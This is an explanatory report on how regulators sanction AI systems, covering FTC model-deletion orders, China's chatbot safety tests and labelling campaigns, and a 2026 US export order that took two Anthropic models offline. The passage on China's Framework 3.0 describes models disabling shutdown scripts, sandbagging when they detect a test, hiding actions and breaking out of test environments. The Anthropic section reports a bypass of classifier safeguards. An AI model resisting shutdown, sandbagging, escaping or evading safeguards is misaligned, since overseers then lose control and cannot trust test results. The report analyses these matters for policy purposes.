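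This can make the sanction arbitrary. Suppose a company trains a model on ten million photos, one million of them from customers it deceived. It deletes the model, retrains on the other nine million and may lose little except time and computing costs. A company that took all ten million from deceived customers has to find a new collection. A third company might have spent heavily on a general-purpose model in which the misused photos are a tiny fraction of the data. It would lose the most, although it may have deceived the fewest people, and regulators might hesitate to order such an expensive deletion.

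The FTC allowed Everalbum to keep working on face recognition. Before using biometric data from its consumer apps for that purpose again, the company had to explain every intended use, separately from its privacy policy, and get each user's express consent. Products offered only outside the United States were exempt.

The company had shut down Ever in September 2020, months before the settlement, and later renamed itself Paravision. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision said it sold face recognition to businesses and governments, and that its technology was among the highest ranked in independent tests. It trained the models for this technology on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images from suppliers outside the United States and Europe. The order's consent rule does not cover those images because they don't come from users of the company's own apps. Deleting the Ever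 models evidently did not put Paravision out of business, though its report does not give the cost.

### WW and Kurbo

Kurbo was a weight-management app owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and marketed to children as young as eight. American law requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. According to CyberScoop, the FTC alleged that Kurbo let people sign up as 13 or older and then change their age in the app, and did not properly tell parents how much data it collected.

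The Justice Department brought the case for the FTC, and a federal court approved the settlement in March 2022. WW and Kurbo had to pay $1.5 million, because the FTC can seek fines under the children's privacy law even for a first offence (the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*).

The companies had to delete the data from every child's account unless a parent had received direct notice and given consent. They also had 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with children's data from Kurbo, and had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

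Kurbo could keep operating if it followed the children's privacy law. It had to delete new data within a year of a child last using the app. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the companies also had to tell the FTC how they had contacted parents and how many accounts they had notified. The FTC could compare these details with the companies' records, which it could not have done with only a promise of deletion.

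### Rite Aid's five-year ban

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid scanned shoppers' faces in hundreds of stores, looking for suspected thieves, according to the FTC's complaint. When the software matched someone with the company's watchlist, employees might follow or accuse them. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reports the allegation that staff harassed innocent customers.

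The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the accuracy of its facial recognition system, enforced image quality standards, trained staff properly or checked for bias (Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The system produced more false matches in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group (Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*).

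Even when facial recognition is accurate, most of its alerts can be for innocent people. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people visit a chain's stores in a day and two of them are on its watchlist. If the software recognises both but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other shoppers, staff get about 12 alerts, ten of them for innocent people.

The settlement was announced in December 2023, about three years after the scanning ended, so it prevented Rite Aid from bringing the system back. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in March 2024, bans Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores and pharmacies and on its websites. Rite Aid can't avoid the ban by hiring another company to run the system. Employees can still use facial recognition to log in, if they consent.

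Rite Aid also had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. The order attaches conditions to any later use of facial recognition, and these already apply to other biometric surveillance, such as identifying shoppers by voice. They include requirements to:

- assess the risks in writing, and test the system under realistic conditions, before using it and at least once a year;
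- measure whether it makes more mistakes about people of particular races, sexes or ages, or people with disabilities;
- have sound scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate;
- review the watchlist every month and remove images that have caused two or more wrong results;
- tell people when it adds them to the watchlist or acts on a match, unless safety or the security incident itself prevents this;
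- acknowledge complaints within seven days and give an answer within another 30.

Rite Aid must also stop using a system if it has reason to believe that errors could seriously harm people and it can't promptly remove the risk. These conditions are much more detailed than the ones for Grok's return in Indonesia or Malaysia, but they set no maximum error rate. Rite Aid would judge for itself whether it was ready, although the FTC could check its records.

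### Checking that a model is gone

The FTC relied mainly on statements made under penalty of perjury to confirm that these companies had deleted their models. Under the Everalbum order, the FTC can also pose as a customer, interview employees who agree to talk, and require the company to hand over records within ten days.

The FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report at the request of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The compliance report covers the deletion in one sentence, which confirms that Paravision submitted the required statements on time. It doesn't describe any independent check.

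The FTC's order requires stricter checks on Rite Aid's data security than on its deletion of AI models. The company only has to submit a sworn statement that it deleted the models, but an outside assessor must examine its security programme every two years. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor, and no finding may rest primarily on management's assurances.

Even an outside assessor would struggle to prove that no copy exists. Copying a model can take only minutes, and a copy may survive in a backup, on an employee's laptop or with a customer. If customers run their own copies, deletion has the same limits as recalling a downloadable model. The Everalbum order did not specifically require the company to track down copies held by others.

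Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify everyone outside government who had received the images or anything derived from them, send them the FTC's complaint and order, and instruct them to delete the material. It had to demand written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC. If an independent company refused, the FTC might have to bring a separate case. Rite Aid did not have to contact police forces that had received photos.

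Models trained with the help of other models are even harder to trace. Suppose a company uses a banned face recognition model to label a million new photos, then trains a second model on those labels. The second model has learned from customers' photos only indirectly, through the first model's labels. The Everalbum order covers models developed "using" Ever users' biometric data, so the company could argue that the second model is exempt. The Rite Aid order is more likely to include it because it covers anything "derived in whole or in part" from the images.

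Investigators would still have to find the second model. Unusual mistakes that it shares with the first might be a clue, but two models can also make the same mistakes because they share public training data. Reliable records of the data and models used to build each new model would be much better evidence. An order could require an assessor to inspect those records before the original model is deleted, while it is still available for comparison.

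### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that offering this feature was unfair and gave people a tool for deceiving shoppers. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC banned it from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr did not have to delete its model. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

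The FTC cancelled the ban on 22 December 2025. Only two of the commission's five seats were filled at the time, by Ferguson, who was now chairman, and Mark Meador, both Republicans (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025). President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the Rytr decision the first FTC action to carry out that instruction.

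The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, and its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a genuine review. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were breaking the law, or that anyone had published the reviews. On unfairness, the FTC found too little evidence of likely injury and no proper comparison of that injury with the tool's benefits.

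Some of this is persuasive. A ban on a whole service needs better evidence than the possibility of misuse, although someone who generates thousands of reviews probably hasn't tried thousands of products. But the FTC did not rely on any new evidence about Rytr. The main change was in which commissioners had the majority, and the decision repeats arguments from Ferguson's 2024 dissent and quotes it at length.

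The cancellation was also easy to carry out. The FTC can set aside its own order if it decides the public interest requires it. It normally has to give the company 30 days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived that right. The FTC did not need a court's approval. Settlements entered by a court, such as the one with WW and Kurbo, are better protected because a judge would have to approve any change.

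A completed deletion is harder to undo than a ban. If the FTC cancelled the Everalbum order, Paravision would be free of its remaining duties but would not get its old models back. Deletion is therefore more likely to outlast a change in an agency's leadership. But a mistaken order also does more harm, particularly when the company has given up its right to court review.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

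The FTC's first Section 5 privacy case under Ferguson, against the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group, ended without a deletion order. In 2014 OkCupid gave Clarifai, a facial recognition company, nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC alleged that the transfer broke OkCupid's privacy policy and that both companies had tried to obstruct the investigation.

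The settlement, which the agency filed in court in March 2026, bars the companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) does not require them to delete anything or to contact Clarifai. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order also leaves out the compliance programme found in many earlier privacy orders.

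The difference is partly explained by the fact that Clarifai had trained the models and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing, so an order against OkCupid could not simply have made OkCupid delete them. But the FTC could have sought to require OkCupid to notify Clarifai and demand deletion, as it had done with Rite Aid and third parties.

Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It told a member of Congress that it had not shared the data with anyone else. It did not say how long it had used the models. By the time it deleted the photos, it had held them for almost 12 years, long enough for any model trained on them early on to be obsolete.

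## China's sanctions on AI services

China checks many AI services before the public can use them, whereas the FTC usually acted years after a company had built its models. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can later warn, restrict or close a service that breaks the rules, and it doesn't need a court's approval. But the system also enforces political censorship, and the CAC publishes so little about each case that outsiders often can't tell what it did.

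### The check before launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in China. A company that builds a chatbot only for its own staff is exempt.

Article 17 requires a security assessment for any service "with public opinion nature or capable of social mobilization", in the translation used by *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a guide from the law firm Zhong Lun. Officials apply this phrase broadly, to most chatbots that are open to the public. The company must also file details of its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days after launch, so the assessment has to come first.

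A technical document, ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* in translation, explains how to do the assessment. Developers can test the model themselves or hire someone else, and they submit the report when they file the service with the authorities. The 2024 text set these pass marks:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
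|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all the listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third test stops a developer from passing the second with a model that refuses everything. Some of its questions must be about China's political system and history, so a chatbot can't simply avoid those subjects.

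Italy, Indonesia and the FTC set no numerical pass marks like these in their conditions for companies. China's marks are fairly low, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The test can catch a chatbot with poor filters, but it is far too small to detect a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations.

The listed risks include discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and breaches of privacy, as well as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. A developer therefore has to show that its chatbot is politically acceptable in the same report that covers leaks of personal data.

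A company can put a chatbot on a website without completing the assessment, but doing so is illegal. App stores must check that AI apps have completed the assessment and filing, and refuse to list those that have not. If a service is already running, officials can order the company to complete the procedure by a deadline, and suspend the service if it refuses. Some developers evidently skip steps, since the CAC's 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI also examines large models' registration and safety reviews, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

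### Sanctions after launch

The Interim Measures contain few penalties of their own. Under Article 21, officials must first use other laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law. China's legislature amended that law, effective January 2026, raising the fines and extending the law's reach abroad, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains. The amendments also added Article 20, on AI, which sets out general policy and carries no penalty.

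The table lists the sanctions roughly from mild to severe. Two of them come from China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images, voices and video.

| Sanction | Legal basis | When officials can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Summons to a meeting | Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | A fairly large security risk, or a security incident |
| Warning or public criticism | Interim Measures, Article 21 | A breach for which other laws set no penalty |
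| Order to correct the fault by a deadline | Interim Measures, Article 21 | The same |
| Suspension of new registrations | Deep synthesis rules, Article 21 | A fairly large information security risk |
| Suspension of the service | Interim Measures, Article 21 | The company refuses to correct the fault, or the case is serious |
| Removal from app stores | Deep synthesis rules, Article 13 | The app breaks the rules; the store has to act |
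| Fine | Cybersecurity Law, Article 69 | The company fails to stop or remove illegal content |
| Closure of the site or app, or loss of permits or the business licence | Cybersecurity Law, Article 69 | The same failure, if the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious |

Officials often combine several of the milder measures. They don't have to try each one in turn, and can go straight to suspension in a serious case. The amended law also makes leniency easier. The new Article 73 lets authorities reduce or waive a penalty for a minor or first violation, or if the company has already corrected the fault, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

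Suspending new registrations is a useful middle step that most of the other regimes lack. If a chatbot with two million users starts giving dangerous medical advice after an update, closing registration doesn't protect those users, but it keeps new users from being exposed. It also gives the company a reason to fix the problem quickly, without interrupting service for existing users. Suspension would suit a fault that affects a few users at a time better than one that is hurting people now.

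The fines are small by European standards. Article 69 caps them at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases, and at 1 million yuan for a responsible manager. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and several of China's most popular AI apps, has annual revenue of well over $100 billion, so it takes in the maximum fine in less than eight minutes. As with Cruise, losing permission to operate is the bigger threat. China Daily's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development* lists suspension, closure and revocation of business licences among the penalties for serious offences.

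Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC have a foreign service blocked for breaking the rules, much as Indonesia blocked Grok.

### The labelling cases

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, require a service to put a noticeable label on realistic AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's data. The hidden label helps a social network identify an AI-generated video even if the person posting it has cropped out the visible one.

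The first sanctions against apps came within three months. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance services that had not labelled AI-generated content properly: Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, where people create and talk to AI characters; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. The CAC had told its local offices to summon the operators, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026). China Daily reported that the offices also issued warnings, ordered the services to correct the fault and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel". TechNode's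 *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures among the rules the services had broken.

ByteDance's services therefore faced only the milder sanctions. The CAC did not announce a suspension, removal from app stores or a fine on the company, and no further action against the three services over labelling is publicly known. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, so those for staff could have been anything from a reprimand to a fine. The CAC also did not publish a deadline, a description of the repairs or confirmation that the labels now worked.

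It is also unclear why the apps in November were removed from app stores when ByteDance's were not. Their developers may have ignored earlier warnings, or the apps may have had worse faults. The CAC may also have hesitated to remove Jianying over missing labels because doing so would have inconvenienced far more people. If the CAC published its reasons, other companies could work out what would get their own apps removed.

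### Enforcement by campaign

The CAC does much of its enforcement in campaigns. Local offices and platforms look for one kind of violation over several months, and the CAC then publishes the totals. Most of the people affected are users. In February 2026, for example, the CAC reported penalties against 13,421 accounts over unlabelled AI content and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026)).

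The second phase of the 2026 campaign was larger. By 2 September, authorities and platforms had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against about 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites, apps and similar services, according to the CAC's notice of that date. The figures are broken down by target and don't show whether the CAC warned most of the 2,400 services or closed them, so they can't be read as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions, despite the similar proportions.

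One group of cases in the September notice concerned four AI platforms where characters' profiles or conversations contained sexual material or other content harmful to children. The CAC said platforms that refused to correct this would face a warning, a fine, removal from app stores or closure. It replaced part of each platform's name with asterisks, so parents can't easily tell which apps to avoid.

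Companies do much of the work. Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers retest apps already in their stores, and chatbot developers such as ByteDance and Alibaba have tightened their filters. Zhejiang's local office gave each major platform its own compliance advice, while Guangdong's pressed the makers of several apps to correct specific faults. Relying on companies is quick and needs few officials, but a platform will remove too much if it fears punishment for missing illegal content and rarely suffers for removing lawful content.

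The campaign also covers content that is hardly dangerous. The first group of cases in the notice involved people who used AI to make silly video versions of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*. The CAC calls such videos "digital swill". They take up the same enforcement effort as AI-generated pictures of fake disasters, which can cause panic.

### What Framework 3.0 adds

On 14 September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third version of its guide to AI risks, which it drafted under the CAC's guidance. The earlier tests for chatbots concentrate on unacceptable answers, while the framework gives more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

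It describes three kinds of behaviour that would make a dangerous system harder to stop:

- models that received an instruction to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working;
- models that noticed they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done;
- models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores, much as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face.

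The first is a problem for any regime where a regulator orders a company to switch off its system, because such an order assumes that the company can. The second undermines any rule that relies on test results, including China's own assessment before launch. The framework also points out that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers can't update every copy. The EU would face the same difficulty in recalling an open model.

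The framework grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed, and matches the safeguards to the grade. A capable agent that runs a factory would need more protection than a simple one that sorts one person's email. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, the website of China's national radio, quotes officials who want companies to assess themselves, outside experts to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, admitted in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

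The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). It creates no new sanction, and a company can't lose its licence solely for ignoring it.

It could still become important, because the *Basic Safety Requirements* also came from TC260 and began as a technical document, not a law. Developers had to follow it anyway, since they needed an assessment report to file their services, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. If officials added a shutdown test to that assessment, a model that disabled its shutdown script might never reach the public. Until they do, China's pre-launch check will remain much better at detecting forbidden answers than at detecting a model that resists being switched off.

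### Speed without independent review

The CAC's main advantage is that it can act without persuading anyone else. A national authority in the EU has to evaluate a system and hear from the company first, and the 26 other governments can then object to its decision. Ofcom needs a court order to have a website blocked. The CAC can instruct a local office to summon a company and an app store to remove its product. It is harder to tell how quickly the CAC acts in a particular case, because its notices rarely say when officials discovered the fault. ByteDance's services were still breaking the labelling rules in some way almost eight months after the rules took effect in September. The CAC may have acted within days of discovering the problem, or it may have tolerated it since the rules began.

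Authorities must offer a company a hearing before closing its service or revoking its licence, and the company has five working days to request one. Once penalised, it can apply for an administrative review or sue, but the penalty normally stays in force in the meantime. A summons is even harder to contest because it isn't legally a penalty.

These rights are weak because the bodies that hear challenges are not independent. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, which leads China's courts too. California's DMV likewise holds the first hearing on its own orders, but Waymo could then go to a court that does not answer to the governor. A Chinese company also has to stay on good terms with the agency that will decide on its next product, so a lawsuit is unattractive even if the company would win. The CAC therefore has much less reason than Ofcom or Italy's Garante to worry about losing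 in court, which is probably one reason it acts quickly.

Without effective review, officials can use safety powers for censorship, and Chinese law doesn't require them to separate the two. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A chatbot breaks these rules if it accurately describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or helps a fraudster imitate someone's voice, and the regulator can impose much the same sanctions in either case.

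A democracy could copy much of China's procedure but leave out the politics. It could require a test before launch, publish the pass marks and let its regulator stop new registrations, using a list of risks that contained no political opinions. But it would also need courts that could strike items off the list, and a company that challenged an item in court would slow the regulator down.

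## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

China's internet regulator can close an AI service without going to court, and the US Commerce Department did much the same in June 2026. It sent a letter telling Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude chatbot, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public version stayed off for almost three weeks.

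The department relied on export-control law, which is normally used to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from hostile countries. This was the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). No court decided whether the law allowed this use.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

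Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that blocked requests for what looked like help with a cyberattack.

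American and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No law required Anthropic to get permission to release the model. A week before the launch, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release, but it was not yet running.

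On Thursday night Amazon told the administration that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

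The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any "foreign person", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad. The term included many of Anthropic's own staff, and would include a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

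Americans could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic says it shut them out too because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That is plausible for a service with hundreds of millions of users on a Friday evening. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, says a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative.

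### Did Anthropic refuse to fix a serious flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still advises the president, gave the administration's side the next day. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports his complaint that Anthropic had put its consumer model ahead of safety after lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

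Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor abilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so recalling models over narrow flaws would stop nearly every new release.

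The two accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that the model was still running when the letter arrived. They disagree about whether the flaw was serious enough to justify the request.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on that point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names eight other models, some much weaker, that could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. But the tests were Anthropic's own, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check its case.

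The government may have worried more about a future, more serious bypass than about this one. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. If so, a more serious bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public hacking abilities that they couldn't get elsewhere. Semafor, a news site, also reported, citing one source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is little reason to restrict a model that never had most of them. Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised Chinese access during the talks about the flaw.

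In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer (2026) says the underlying disagreement is over whether the government should control a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do, or whenever it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first test. The second is easier to apply because the agency doesn't have to know what every other model can do, but this test could cover nearly every advanced model.

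The rule used earlier to decide whether to suspend Corrin, the medical-line system, supports the first test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers might do $500 million of harm with Fable 5 in a month and that a shutdown costs $50 million. If attackers have no alternative and the shutdown prevents 90 per cent of the harm, it is worth the cost when the chance of that harm exceeds 11 per cent. If nine in ten of the prevented attacks would go ahead with another model instead, the shutdown prevents only 9 per cent of the harm. The chance of harm would then have to exceed 111 per cent, which is impossible, so no evidence of danger could justify the shutdown.

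### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually publishes a rule that lists a technology and the destinations for which exporters need a licence. BIS can act faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular kind of transaction immediately and without public comment. BIS had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced AI chips to China.

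A licence requirement is formally milder than a ban because the company can apply for permission, but the company must stop the activity it covers until BIS grants the licence.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
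- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Under the first provision, "unacceptable risk" refers to where a product might end up, so the product doesn't need to be faulty. The letter fits that provision awkwardly because it required a licence for a Norwegian hospital over a danger from Chinese or Russian spies. Commerce could answer that a spy can pose as a Norwegian customer, but Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

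Under the second provision, Commerce must consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had taken these steps and on what basis it could skip them.

### Is using a model remotely an "export"?

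When an engineer in Oslo asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs in a data centre and she receives its answer. She doesn't receive the model's weights, so she can't run her own copy. Anthropic has clearly sold her a service, but it is much less clear that it has exported anything the law controls.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

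| What Commerce might control | Why it could count as an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | An answer could contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a hacking tool | Most answers contain nothing of the kind |
| Any use of the model | It gives foreigners the benefit of the technology | Export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

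Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, thought the order had a plausible legal framework, but that the theories that fit the law best didn't justify such a broad ban. A control on model weights would apply to foreign employees at Anthropic who handle them, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards. A control on dangerous answers could justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate those answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

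Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. Someone chatting with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, design or source code.

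Commerce's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Enough access could therefore transfer some of the technology, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that if handing over object code isn't a release despite that risk, chatting with a model shouldn't count as one just because distillation is possible. The comparison is good but not decisive, because the regulations expressly exclude object code and don't mention distillation.

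Commerce's own record also counts against it. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and all three were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought BIS couldn't already do so, although a bill that hasn't become law is only weak evidence of what an older law means.

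Sanctions law might not have been a safer choice. The Treasury already uses emergency economic powers to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the statute granting those powers protects "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers.

### Why no court ruled on the order

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued, among other grounds, that the order went beyond the export-control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

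Anthropic negotiated with the government, meeting officials almost every day, and is not publicly known to have challenged the order in court. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, a lawsuit could have taken months, and open hostility with the administration could have made it harder for the company to sell shares to the public, which it was preparing to do. Export-control decisions are also hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A company generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

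The dispute ended so quickly that Commerce's legal theory went untested, and Commerce can still use it against another developer. The FTC's settlements over deleted models left their legal basis untested for similar reasons.

### How the two models returned

Commerce eased the order for Mythos 5 first, while Fable 5 remained blocked. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide the model to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

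It made sense to release Mythos 5 first, even though it has fewer safeguards, because its safety depends mainly on Anthropic knowing who is using it. Fable 5 has to be safe even when Anthropic doesn't know the user. The easing was an operational restriction on who could use Mythos 5. Commerce could have started with that restriction on 12 June by putting the existing Mythos 5 users on an approved list, which would have let organisations that were using it to defend their networks keep access.

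On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick said the decision was based on the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and then to the big cloud platforms.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse.

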